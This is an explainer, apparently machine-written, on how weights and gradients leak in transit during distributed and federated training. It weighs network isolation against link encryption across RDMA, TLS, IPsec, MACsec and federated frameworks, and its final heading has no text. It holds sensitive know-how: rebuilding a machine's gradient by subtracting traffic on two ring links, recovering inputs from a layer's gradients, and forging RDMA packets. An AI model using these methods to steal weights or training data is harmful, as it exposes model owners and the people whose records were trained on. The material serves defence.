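# Leakage of model weights and gradients in transit during distributed and federated training

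## What training sends over the network and who can read it

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines at once. A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's errors. At each step, a machine runs some training examples through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient. The gradient contains one number per weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error on those examples. The machine then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Because each machine processes only part of the examples or holds only part of the model, the machines have to keep sending each other gradients, weights or both.

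Large models generally have to be trained on more than one graphics processor (GPU). The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes (GB). *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for training at four to ten times the size of the weights alone. For this model, that is 560 GB to 1.4 terabytes, more than one GPU holds.

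Someone who reads the traffic may obtain the model's weights or gradients. The weights, together with the model's design, are enough to run the model. The gradients depend on the training examples and can reveal them, which matters if the examples are medical records or private messages. To protect the traffic, engineers have proposed isolating the network, encrypting every link, hiding each machine's contribution from the server that combines them by addition, or running both ends inside hardware that can prove which code it is running. Which of these makes sense depends on what is sent and who can read it.

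### What each kind of training puts on the wire

In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the examples. The machines then add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every machine the same sum, so they all make the same change and their copies stay identical. If the copies start out equal, the machines don't need to send each other the weights. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs train a small model of 128 million parameters. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (word fragments) and then joins one all-reduce over a 256-megabyte gradient. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so the gradient for the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB.

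In sharded training, the weights cross the network too. Each machine stores only a slice of them and fetches the other slices when it needs them; ZeRO-3 and FSDP are the best-known versions. *The Big Send-off* (2025) describes the two operations involved. An all-gather collects the slices of weights into a complete copy, and a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and gives each machine one slice of the sum. In a simplified account, each training step uses one all-gather before the model processes the examples, another before it computes the gradient, and a reduce-scatter at the end. Each operation moves roughly one model's worth of data per machine, for a total of three. The all-reduce in ordinary data-parallel training moves two, which gives the 1.5 times increase in traffic that Avesani and colleagues cite. The type of data sent matters more for secrecy than the extra volume, because about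 two thirds of the bytes are now weights, and the weights cross the network twice in every step.

Engineers also split the computation. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few consecutive layers of the model, and tensor parallelism divides single layers among several machines. The machines send each other activations, which are the intermediate values each layer computes from the training text, and the matching error signals on the way back. In a model 8,192 numbers wide, a passage of 2,048 tokens produces about 34 megabytes (MB) of activations at each boundary between machines. Tensor parallelism in its basic form needs four all-reduces of messages this size per layer and step, so operators usually confine it to one server. Large runs combine these methods. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with data, tensor, pipeline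 and context parallelism (which splits long texts) together.

Federated learning is used when data has to stay with the clients that hold it, which may be phones or hospitals. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a round of training. A server broadcasts the current model, each client trains it on private data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model for the next round. An update is either a gradient or the difference between a client's new and old weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights sent to each client and the update it returns would each be 140 GB per round.

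Many federated projects only want to fine-tune an existing model. They can freeze its weights and train adapters, which are small matrices added alongside the large ones. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) lists FedLoRA and FedPETuning among the methods meant to reduce communication and memory this way. A square weight matrix 8,192 numbers on a side takes 134 MB, while a pair of adapter matrices measuring 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 takes about half a megabyte. Once each client has the frozen model, only the adapters cross the network.

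The federated pattern has since returned to industrial training. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each data centre trains alone for many steps and then sends the change in its weights as a single update. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) notes that each update is as large as the model, though a later variant cuts each value to 4 bits, which would shrink a 140 GB update to 35 GB. In Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central synchronizer pulls fragments of each site's current weights and sends updated fragments back, so weights cross the network in both directions.

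### Ring all-reduce

For large messages, libraries generally use a ring to add up the machines' gradients. If each machine instead sent a full copy of its gradient to all the others, then with eight machines and a 140 GB gradient, every machine would send 980 GB per step.

The N machines form a logical circle, each sending only to the next, and each cuts its gradient into N equal slices. Every machine first sends one slice to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that slice and passes the result on. After N − 1 transfers, each machine holds one slice summed across all N machines. Another N − 1 transfers pass the summed slices around the circle until every machine has all of them. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

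*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) illustrates the ring with three GPUs. Machine 0 holds the slices a₀, b₀ and c₀, machine 1 holds a₁, b₁ and c₁, and machine 2 holds a₂, b₂ and c₂. Following the scheme through, the link from machine 0 to machine 1 carries this:

| Transfer | On the link from machine 0 to machine 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | a₀ |
| 2 | c₂ + c₀ |
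| 3 | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ |
| 4 | a₀ + a₁ + a₂ |

With N machines, each link carries 2(N − 1) transfers, each the size of the gradient divided by N, so the total is 2(N − 1)/N times the gradient's size. For the 140 GB gradient, that is 245 GB with eight machines and just under 280 GB with 1,024. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) gives a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan that some machine in any all-reduce must send at least this much, so the traffic can be reduced further only by compressing the gradient.

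The first row of the table is the main concern because it is a piece of one machine's gradient before anything has been added to it. That piece is 17.5 GB with eight machines, but with 1,024 it shrinks to 137 MB, about the size of a single large weight matrix. However, NCCL processes a long gradient one buffer at a time and repeats the ring for each, so the raw data comes from all over the model.

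An eavesdropper, meaning someone who reads a link without taking part in the training, can learn more by reading two links. Machine 0 receives c₂ and sends c₂ + c₀, so subtracting the first from the second gives c₀. The same subtraction works for every slice the machine passes on, so an eavesdropper on both sides of a machine can rebuild its whole gradient, up to rounding. All-reduce therefore does not hide each machine's gradient from someone reading the links, even though the machines end up with only the sum. If a library adds up the gradients inside each server before using the network, the first slice to leave already combines gradients from that server's GPUs, which gives some protection.

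### What a raw gradient gives away

Even a single layer is enough to show that gradients can be unsafe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) wrote in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that people had long believed sharing them was safe.

In a layer that computes y = Wx + b, x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Training produces an error signal for each output, which is how much the error would change if that output rose slightly. Each weight in a row of W multiplies one entry of x, so its gradient is the error signal times that entry. The bias is added to the output, so its gradient is the error signal alone. Dividing the row's gradient by the bias gradient cancels the error signal and leaves x.

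For example, if the input is x = (3, 1) and the error signal is 0.5, then the row of the weight gradient is (1.5, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the row by the bias gradient gives (3, 1), the exact input. This requires neither the weights nor the correct answer, and it works for any row whose error signal is not zero.

Real gradients are harder to invert, although the arithmetic of training isn't designed to hide the inputs. With two examples in the batch, the gradients add up and the division returns a weighted average of the two inputs. In a language model, every token position contributes its own term, so even one sentence behaves like a batch. Many current models also leave out the biases, in which case a row from a single input still gives x up to an unknown scale. Recovering data from whole networks and large batches requires more complex methods, such as the search Zhu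 and colleagues introduced for made-up inputs whose gradient matches the captured one.

### From the server to the open internet

Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection between a computer's parts, or over faster dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Avraham and colleagues put the speed of the dedicated links at hundreds of gigabytes per second. Avesani and colleagues note that traffic inside the server is hard to inspect without special hardware. Realistically, anyone who reads it already controls the machine: the cloud provider's staff, an intruder with administrator rights, or conceivably a co-tenant (another customer on the same hardware) who has broken through the separation between customers.

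Traffic between servers crosses the cluster's network at tens of gigabytes per second. Clusters rely on RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards read and write another machine's memory without involving its operating system. RDMA runs over either InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network, or Ethernet, where the traffic is much easier to read. Cisco (2025), which sells the switches, explains that the common Ethernet version, RoCEv2, wraps RDMA data in standard UDP/IP packets, the kind that carry much internet traffic. Avesani and colleagues recorded gradient exchanges on their own seven-server cluster with tcpdump, a free packet-capture program. They were measuring traffic bursts, but an unencrypted capture can also contain the gradients themselves.

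The most obvious reader is the network operator, who can have a switch copy traffic to a spare port. A co-tenant could also read traffic if several customers share the network and a misconfiguration exposes one customer's packets to another. Someone with access to the building could tap a cable. Operators usually give GPU traffic its own network, and Cisco describes separate networks for storage, management and outside connections. The storage network deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are full copies of the current weights, and on a shared storage system each checkpoint crosses that network as a file. Even a cluster that runs plain data parallelism, which keeps weights off the GPU network, sends them to storage.

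Some training now spans several sites. *PowerScale* (2026) names Microsoft's AI superfactory as a deployment that splits one model across data centres, which sends activations over the lines between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a Decoupled DiLoCo run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Long lines run outside the sites that the training company controls. Reddy's simulated 1,000 km connection has amplifiers between 80 km stretches of fibre, so about a dozen pieces of equipment stand along the route. The telecom carrier can read any unencrypted traffic, and so can anyone who gains access to the fibre, including a state agency with the carrier's cooperation. They can also record the traffic now and study it later.

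Federated learning and volunteer training send data over the public internet, through home and office connections. In Pluralis Research's Agora run, 330 contributor nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way over 40 days. The model was split into a pipeline of seven stages. Machines with different owners sent each other compressed activations and gradients, while machines on the same stage averaged a small share of their weights. Pluralis stresses that no single participant ever held the full weights. This limits what one participant can take, but it offers less assurance against an observer who can watch many participants' connections.

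*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each participant compressed its updates and uploaded them to cloud storage that all the others could read, without having to intercept any traffic. The scheme keeps 64 of every 4,096 values and stores each in 14 bits, or about 2 GB per upload for a 72-billion-parameter model. The project trained on public web text and released its weights, so it had little to keep secret, but the same design could expose patient information if used with hospital data.

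The remaining reader is the server that combines the updates. Clients send it their updates deliberately, so it doesn't need to eavesdrop. Researchers often assume the server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Li and colleagues add that an attacker may hijack the server partway through training. The problem remains without a server. Zhu and colleagues observe that in a ring, any participant can play the same role towards its neighbour.

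### Encryption, key exchange and attestation

Authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM, scrambles a message with a secret key that the sender and receiver share, and attaches a short tag computed with the same key. Someone without the key can't read the message but can still see its size and timing. If anyone alters the message in transit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it.

The two machines must first agree on that shared key, and they may have to do so over a network that others can read. In a key exchange, each machine keeps a secret number and sends the other a public value derived from it. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same key. Computing the key from the public values alone is meant to be infeasible. The machines must also check each other's identity, or an attacker between them could run a separate exchange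 with each.

The sender may also need to know what the receiving machine will do with the data, and attestation addresses this concern. The receiving machine's processor signs a statement of which code it is running, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the sender checks the statement before releasing any secrets. The code typically runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

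Encrypting a link protects data in transit between machines. Data in use, meaning data a processor is working on, normally has to be unencrypted. In a ring, each machine decrypts its neighbour's slice to add its own, and an ordinary federated server decrypts each update before adding it to the rest. Encrypting the links therefore stops the carrier or someone tapping a cable from reading the data, but anyone who runs or administers the server or a neighbouring machine in the ring can read as much as before.

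## The case for leaving traffic unencrypted on an isolated network

Some of the most widely used training software is designed to send its traffic unencrypted. Its developers believe protection should come from isolating the network. If only the training machines can reach each other, encrypting every message slows training and adds very little protection.

### What PyTorch and Amazon tell their users

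Many labs write and run training code with PyTorch, an open-source library whose torch.distributed package handles communication between machines. According to the *Security Policy* for PyTorch 2.6.0, the package is for "internal communication only" and not for untrusted networks. For performance, its components send messages unencrypted and don't check whether a connecting machine has permission. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. The developers treat a closed network as a condition of using the package and don't count any of this as a vulnerability.

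Other projects have accepted that condition. *CVE-2024-48063*, from the Linux distribution Debian, calls a reported way to run code through PyTorch's distributed features a "non issue" because PyTorch documents those features for internal use only. vLLM, a program for running language models, builds on PyTorch. Its *Security* page warns that all communication between machines is "insecure by default" and tells users to put the machines on an isolated network.

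Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs training jobs on its managed service SageMaker in a private cloud network by default, and customers can choose to encrypt traffic between machines. In *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, as it stood in September 2026, AWS explains that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as weights, and not the dataset. It warns that encryption can make training take longer, and therefore cost more, especially for deep learning. It also advises healthcare customers to encrypt.

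The remark about weights is accurate but not very reassuring, because the weights are the main thing worth stealing from a company that has spent months training a model. Gradients also cross the network, and they can reveal the training data, as the single-layer example showed. AWS's advice to healthcare customers may only reflect regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the traffic contains nothing sensitive.

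The worry about speed is reasonable, because with the eight machines and 140 GB gradient of the earlier example, each machine would have to encrypt 245 GB per step and decrypt the same amount. RDMA also bypasses the main processor, where encryption software normally runs, so the network cards would have to do the encryption. Encrypted forms of RDMA exist, but the original design did not include encryption.

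### How operators isolate a training network

A private cloud network is a section of the provider's network that software reserves for one customer. The customer's packets may share cables and switches with other traffic, but the provider's software delivers them only within that section unless the customer opens a route out. Customers can add firewall rules to limit which machines may connect and on which ports.

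Operators of large GPU clusters usually keep GPU traffic on a separate network. *Securing OCI InfiniBand SuperClusters*, by Nikhil Shetty of Oracle, calls this the back-end network, and distinguishes it from the front-end network, which connects to storage, other services and sometimes the internet. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a machine must authenticate itself before it can use the back-end network, and the switch port then gives it access only to its own cluster.

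InfiniBand separates customers with a 16-bit partition key in the header of every data packet. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values, and the last bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Two limited members of a partition can't exchange packets. A central controller, the subnet manager, gives each network card and switch a table of permitted keys, and these devices drop packets that don't match. Oracle creates a partition for each customer's cluster. It also makes every customer machine a limited member of a default partition, where the machine can reach the subnet manager but no other customer.

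NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment, presents InfiniBand's keys as an alternative to encryption. Its *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* contrasts them with cryptography on every byte, "which can impact speed". The network hardware enforces the keys, so an intruder with full control of a server's operating system supposedly can't override them.

The simplest arrangement is a single-tenant cluster, where one organization uses all the machines. Physical security still matters, because partition keys and firewalls don't stop someone who enters the building and taps a cable. The measures vLLM's developers recommend include a dedicated network, firewalls and limits on physical access.

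### An intruder who can already read memory

An intruder with administrator rights on a training machine can read its memory, which holds weights, training examples, and gradients not yet combined with those from other machines, so the intruder doesn't have to reconstruct anything. If the machine encrypts its traffic in software, its memory also holds the encryption keys. Sharded training offers little protection, because all the weights still pass through every machine. A patient intruder could copy the whole model from one machine, whether or not the links were encrypted. On this argument, the operator should focus on keeping intruders off the machines.

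The argument is a good one for attackers who have broken into a machine, but many of the people who could read the traffic have not. A technician who can copy traffic from a switch may have no account on the servers, and someone who taps a cable doesn't need one. Encrypting the links would keep both from reading the data.

With PyTorch, the argument is also partly circular. Someone who reaches the network can run code on the training machines, and so read their memory, because PyTorch's components don't check who is connecting. If the machines authenticated each other, as they should when they set up an encrypted link, network access alone would no longer be enough to run code on them.

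Defenders of unencrypted traffic have a better argument about how much of the other machines' traffic one compromised machine can see. As NVIDIA explains in its security guidelines, InfiniBand switches send each packet to an address that the subnet manager has assigned, whereas an Ethernet switch may send a packet out of several ports if it doesn't recognize the destination. An intruder on one InfiniBand machine therefore shouldn't receive traffic between two others. Reading it would normally require access to a switch or cable, or a way around RDMA's own checks.

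### Why memory keys and sequence numbers are not encryption

When one machine writes part of a gradient into another's memory, the packet's header contains a routing address, a connection number, a sequence number, a memory key and the memory address to write to. The gradient data comes next, followed by two checksums.

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes how the receiving network card checks an incoming packet. The card verifies the checksums and looks up the connection, then compares the packet's sequence number with its own counter, and finally checks whether the memory key allows this connection to use the requested part of memory. If every check passes, the card writes the data.

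These checks control which packets the card accepts, but they don't hide the packets' contents. The gradient and the memory key both travel unencrypted, so anyone who captures the packet can read them. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the common Ethernet version of RDMA, which exposes both headers and data unless the operator adds encryption.

The word "key" probably causes some of the confusion. NVIDIA states in its guidelines that InfiniBand keys are access tokens and "not involved in cryptographic operations", but in a June 2026 post about its partition keys, it describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated". The guidelines are correct, because a partition key is a number that the hardware looks up in a table and does not encrypt any data.

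The checks are also weak protection against forgery. Sequence numbers, which catch lost and repeated packets, have only 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values. Even the shortest AES key has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a packet can compute a new one. With authenticated encryption, an attacker can't compute a valid tag for the altered packet without the key.

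### What ReDMArk and NeVerMore showed

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2021) tested how far attackers could exploit these weaknesses in *ReDMArk*. They found the existing protections insufficient against attackers in the network and on the machines connected to it. The researchers inserted forged packets by impersonating another machine, accessed memory without permission and disrupted service. In slides on the work, Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities and six implemented attacks.

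Weaknesses in RDMA could give a legitimate user of one machine unauthorized access to memory on another, even if they have no account there and never broke into it. This matters most for the argument about intruders, whose defenders assume that anyone inside the network can already read the important memory.

*NeVerMore* showed that a user without administrator rights could insert packets into other people's connections on the same network card. The attack worked on both Ethernet and InfiniBand, even though engineers had considered it impossible to forge native InfiniBand packets. The researchers used it to gain unauthorized access to remote disks through RDMA storage, which lets a machine use disks elsewhere on the network. If those disks hold checkpoints, someone with an ordinary account on a badly configured cluster might conceivably reach the weights this way.

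One result supports the case for isolation. The attack still worked when the researchers encrypted the link with IPsec, a standard for encrypting network packets. Two users who share a network card also share its encrypted link, and the receiving card couldn't tell their packets apart. Encrypting traffic between machines therefore didn't stop a dishonest user already on one of them. However, Taranov and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls a different machine on the network, and IPsec does block that attacker's forged data packets.

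Neither study shows an outsider breaking into a properly isolated network, and the *NeVerMore* attackers could already send packets to their victims. Newer network cards may also behave differently from the Mellanox and Broadcom models tested. The results matter less for a cluster with a handful of trusted users than for one shared by hundreds of people or several companies. They also understate the danger on an unencrypted network, because Taranov and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not read existing traffic and had to guess the numbers in the packet headers. Anyone who can capture an unencrypted packet can read those numbers.

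### A private address that PyTorch ignored

A GPU server normally has several network interfaces, such as one for the closed back-end network and another for the front-end network. A program that waits for connections can listen on one interface or on all of them. *CVE-2025-47277 Detail*, published by the US standards institute NIST in May 2025, records a case in which the software listened on more interfaces than its user had specified.

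vLLM can split the work of running a model across machines and pass intermediate results between them. Users gave it a private network address for this, expecting it to accept connections only there. vLLM passed the address to TCPStore, a PyTorch component that machines use to exchange control information. But TCPStore used the address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface, so a port meant for the private network was also open on the machine's other network interfaces.

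According to GitLab's entry on the case, someone reported this privately to PyTorch, whose developers decided the behaviour was intentional. vLLM's developers then worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing TCPStore to use only the chosen interface. A different vLLM component had a similar problem at about the same time. OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025) describes a connection that also listened on every interface when vLLM ran across several machines.

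The flaw affected only one configuration of vLLM, which runs models rather than training them, in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. TCPStore also doesn't carry gradients during training. But PyTorch training jobs use TCPStore too, and PyTorch's developers say it is one of the components that accept connections without checks. If an operator wrongly believes the network is private, an outsider may be able to run code on the machine and read everything in its memory.

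Defenders of isolation can reply that the operators had never fully isolated their networks, so isolation itself didn't fail here. vLLM's developers had told users in the documentation to keep this interface on a secured network, and a firewall would have blocked outside connections however TCPStore behaved. A careful operator uses several barriers instead of relying on one setting in one program.

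Relying on isolation means that somebody has to set up every barrier correctly and keep it that way as machines come and go. A mistake may go unnoticed, because training continues normally with a port open to the wrong network. In a June 2026 post, NVIDIA admits that customers underuse its isolation features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It adds that even a minor configuration error in separating tenants can compromise proprietary data. NVIDIA had a reason to stress the danger because it was introducing a tool to automate the settings, but it also sells isolation as an alternative to encryption. A configuration mistake does less harm with authenticated encryption, because a packet that reaches the wrong network is still unreadable and a stranger without a key can't join the job.

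### Where isolation is enough and where it fails

The case for leaving traffic unencrypted is strongest for a single-tenant cluster in one building, run by staff the organization trusts. Few outsiders can get near the cables, and many of the people who could read the traffic can log in to the machines anyway. Encrypting the links would mostly guard against a wiretap or a dishonest network technician. An organization may reasonably accept that risk, though perhaps not if its weights are valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to recruit the technician. The isolated network also has to include storage, or checkpoints will leave the network when they are saved.

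Shared clouds are harder to isolate, especially when customers rent whole machines and have administrator rights on them. Shetty writes that InfiniBand's designers didn't have hostile tenants in mind. For example, partitions rely on a hardware identifier in each network card to determine which cluster a machine belongs to. Oracle's engineers found that a customer with administrator rights could change these identifiers, although NVIDIA calls faking them "nearly impossible". Oracle now records every identifier at the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which identifier belongs at each switch port. The subnet manager shuts any port where the wrong identifier appears.

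Oracle also gives every device its own management key, replaces those keys daily, and blocks customers' machines from posing as the subnet manager. This suggests that a provider can keep tenants apart if it takes measures like these, but a customer has little way of checking that it has. None of these measures encrypts the data, so they don't protect customers from the provider's own staff.

Isolation fails more clearly when training spans several sites, because a partition key doesn't stop someone from reading traffic on the fibre between them. A leased private line carries no other customers' packets, but the carrier can still read unencrypted traffic on it.

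Federated learning usually has no closed network, and the public internet is the kind of network PyTorch's developers warn against. A group of hospitals could approximate a closed network with a virtual private network, but these normally keep outsiders from reading the traffic by encrypting it.

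## The case for encrypting every link

Supporters of encrypting every link argue that no network should be trusted, even one a company built for its own machines. If machines encrypt every message they send each other, a misconfigured firewall, a tapped cable or a bribed technician exposes only encrypted data. In *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) see "widespread agreement that datacenter networks need encryption" and note that Google and Meta already use it in theirs.

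They worry about insiders who can intercept traffic, and attackers who take over one tenant's machines and use badly configured or outdated equipment to attack other tenants. They add that an incident in 2013 sped up the adoption of encryption, apparently meaning the interception of traffic between Google's own data centres that Edward Snowden revealed. Google considered those links private, and companies that train one model across several sites now send weights over the same kind of link.

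### One protected connection, step by step

The usual way to encrypt an update that a hospital sends to a federated server is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. On the web, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS the client does too, which matters here because a stranger who joins as a client will receive the model.

Before training starts, a certificate authority that all participants trust issues one certificate to the hospital and another to the server. Each certificate ties a name to a public key and carries the authority's signature. The holder keeps the matching private key secret.

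In TLS 1.3, the current version, each connection opens with a key exchange. The hospital and the server pick new secret numbers for it and delete them once they have the shared secret. Someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's private key still can't decrypt the recording, unless they can break the key exchange, as a future quantum computer might.

Each side then sends its certificate and signs a digest of the messages so far. The signature is needed because anyone can copy a certificate, while producing the signature requires the private key. The digest covers the public values from the key exchange, so if an attacker ran a separate exchange with each side, the two sides would compute different digests and the signatures would fail verification.

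Both sides feed the shared secret and the digest into a key-derivation function, which produces one key for each direction. With separate keys, an attacker can't send the hospital's own messages back to it and pass them off as the server's.

The update itself crosses the network only at this stage. TLS splits it into records of at most 16,384 bytes, so a 140 GB update takes about 8.5 million of them. The sender encrypts each record with AES-GCM and a fresh nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. TLS makes the nonce by combining a secret starting value with a counter that goes up by one for each record. The receiver keeps the same count, so if an attacker drops, repeats or reorders records, the two counts no longer match and the next tag check fails.

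### What happens if a nonce repeats

AES-GCM turns the key and nonce into a string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the message by XOR, which outputs 1 where the two input bits differ and 0 where they match. The same key and nonce always give the same keystream.

If the keystream starts with 1100 and the sender uses it for two messages, 1011 and 0110, the ciphertexts are 0111 and 1010. XORing the ciphertexts gives 1101, which is also the XOR of the two messages, because the keystream cancels out. Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows the first message can work out the second.

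In training, an attacker may well know one of the two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce. If the first was a public base model and the second a fine-tuned version of it, an eavesdropper can recover the fine-tuned weights exactly. Even if both are secret, two successive versions of a model's weights are nearly identical, so their XOR is mostly zeros in the leading bits of each weight and gives the attacker some idea of which weights changed most. A repeated nonce can also let an attacker work out the secret value AES-GCM uses to compute its authentication tags, and then forge messages.

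The counter in TLS makes such repeats unlikely. They are a bigger risk in home-made schemes with a long-lived key, for example when an operator restores a machine from a snapshot and brings back an old counter along with the key.

### What Flower and FLARE do by default

Federated frameworks often run TLS underneath gRPC, a library that programs use to call each other over a network. NVIDIA's federated learning framework, FLARE, uses mutual TLS by default, according to the company's *Communication Security*. Every participant receives a startup kit with its credentials. Since version 2.5, each client also logs in to get a token, which it attaches to every later message.

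FLARE users can also choose one-way TLS, in which only the server needs a certificate, or "clear", which means no encryption. The clear setting is typically for a server behind a secure proxy, which accepts the clients' encrypted connections and forwards their messages. The updates are then readable inside the proxy. If nothing else protects the connection from the proxy to the server, anyone who intercepts it can also read the updates and the tokens, and could presumably copy the tokens to impersonate a client.

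The command reference for Flower, an open-source framework, lists encryption as the server's default, and an option named "insecure" turns it off. But Flower's basic deployment guide uses that option, and Flower's *Enable TLS connections* explains how to replace it with certificates. Connections between Flower's internal processes stay unencrypted unless the operator sets up TLS for them, and Flower advises keeping these connections inside a trusted network.

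Flower's clients, called SuperNodes, identify themselves by signing a timestamp in each request. By default, this stops one SuperNode from impersonating another, but any SuperNode may connect. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes a stricter mode that admits only SuperNodes whose public keys the operator has registered. Without this mode, a stranger who can reach the server may be able to join the training and receive the model, even if the connection is encrypted.

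### Where each layer decrypts

Operators can also encrypt traffic below the level of individual programs.

| Method | Encrypts between | Where the data is readable again |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Two programs | The receiving program, and any proxy that ends the connection |
| IPsec | Two machines, or gateways at the edge of two sites | The receiving machine, or the whole path behind the gateway |
| PSP | Two network cards | The receiving card and the machine's memory |
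| MACsec | The two ends of one Ethernet link | Every switch along the way |
| Encrypted RDMA | Usually two network cards | The receiving card and the machine's memory |

With IPsec, the operator sets up encryption for a whole machine or site without having to change the programs. The drawback is that users on the same machine may share one encrypted connection, as *NeVerMore* showed.

PSP, which Google designed for data centres, gives each connection its own key. The receiving network card computes each key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store a huge table of keys. Gao and colleagues point out that PSP needs particular network cards, because TLS is faster when the encryption runs in software. They also find that IPsec and PSP are incompatible with trusted execution environments, for which engineers use TLS.

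MACsec encrypts almost the whole Ethernet frame, including the IP addresses inside it. A switch has to decrypt the frame to find its destination, then encrypts it again for the next cable. A gradient that passes through three switches is therefore readable in all three. MACsec protects against someone who taps a cable, but a technician who configures a switch to copy traffic to a spare port may still get plaintext.

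MACsec works better on a long line between two data centres, because if the company runs the equipment at both ends, the carrier's amplifiers and fibre handle only ciphertext.

### Why ordinary TLS does not fit RDMA

RDMA is supposed to spare the main processor work, and running TLS in software would bring that work back. Heer and colleagues found that a server processor couldn't encrypt fast enough to fill a 100-gigabit link, even using all 16 cores. Encrypting in software also leaves the RDMA headers exposed, including the memory key, because the network card adds them after encryption.

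Moving TLS onto the card doesn't fully solve this. A full-size record spans several packets, and its authentication tag comes at the end. A card that writes each packet to memory as it arrives would have stored most of the record before it could check whether anyone had altered it.

Newer data-centre protocols may also deliver messages out of order. Gao and colleagues explain that TLS rejects any record that arrives out of order, and that a new handshake for every message would be impractical. If TLS encrypted the protocol's headers as well, the receiver couldn't reassemble the packets.

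SMT numbers the records separately within each message and gives every message a unique identifier, so messages can arrive in any order and the receiver can still recognize a replayed one. The identifiers and the position of each packet stay readable, so an observer can see how the traffic is divided but not what it contains.

SMT also reuses the TLS circuits in existing network cards. To test this, the researchers changed the protocol number on packets passing through two models of NVIDIA card, and the cards still encrypted the data correctly. However, SMT builds on Homa, a protocol for fast requests between servers, and isn't a drop-in replacement for the RDMA connections that GPUs use.

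### Encryption inside network cards and switches

sRDMA, an earlier design by Taranov and colleagues, puts both encryption and authentication in the network card. Each packet carries a tag computed with a secret key, so an attacker can no longer forge one by guessing its sequence number. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, credit it with good speed but object that it depends on specific hardware and doesn't work with IPsec.

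Heer and colleagues added AES encryption to their own RDMA card, which is built on a reprogrammable chip. Two machines can agree on keys while setting up an RDMA connection, but the setup takes place over a separate TCP connection. That connection would also need protection, or an eavesdropper could pick up the keys.

A more serious weakness is that they used AES in electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block independently. This suits fast hardware, but identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, and gradients can contain long runs of identical blocks. A language model's input layer has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the model doesn't share those weights with its output layer, the rows for tokens missing from the batch have a gradient of exactly zero. ECB encrypts those zeros as one repeated ciphertext block. An eavesdropper who knows how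 the gradient is laid out could see which rows differ from that pattern, and so which words were in the training text.

Bångsbo and colleagues moved encryption into a programmable switch so that servers with ordinary RDMA cards could use it. They chose ECB mode because they didn't know whether the switch could run a safer one efficiently. Each time a packet passes through the switch, it performs one of AES's ten rounds on one block, so a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes. The system never exceeded 2 gigabits per second. The design doesn't address tampering or replay, and packets travel unencrypted from the sending server to the switch, so someone tapping that cable can still read them.

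Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and supercomputer networks, includes encryption in its design. Gao and colleagues list it and Google's Falcon as hardware transports that use PSP. A separate key for each pair of machines would be hard to manage at scale, because 16,384 machines form about 134 million pairs. Ultra Ethernet therefore lets the machines in a job form a "secure domain" and derive their keys from a shared one. But an intruder who extracts the shared key from one machine can probably read the whole job's traffic.

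Commercial network cards already have much of the necessary hardware. NVIDIA (2025) advertises built-in encryption for TLS, IPsec and MACsec on its ConnectX-7, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* lists AES-GCM for IPsec, TLS and PSP. The common Ethernet version of RDMA travels in ordinary IP packets, so a card can wrap those packets in IPsec after building them. This doesn't work for native InfiniBand, which doesn't use IP packets.

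### What cloud providers and NVIDIA offer

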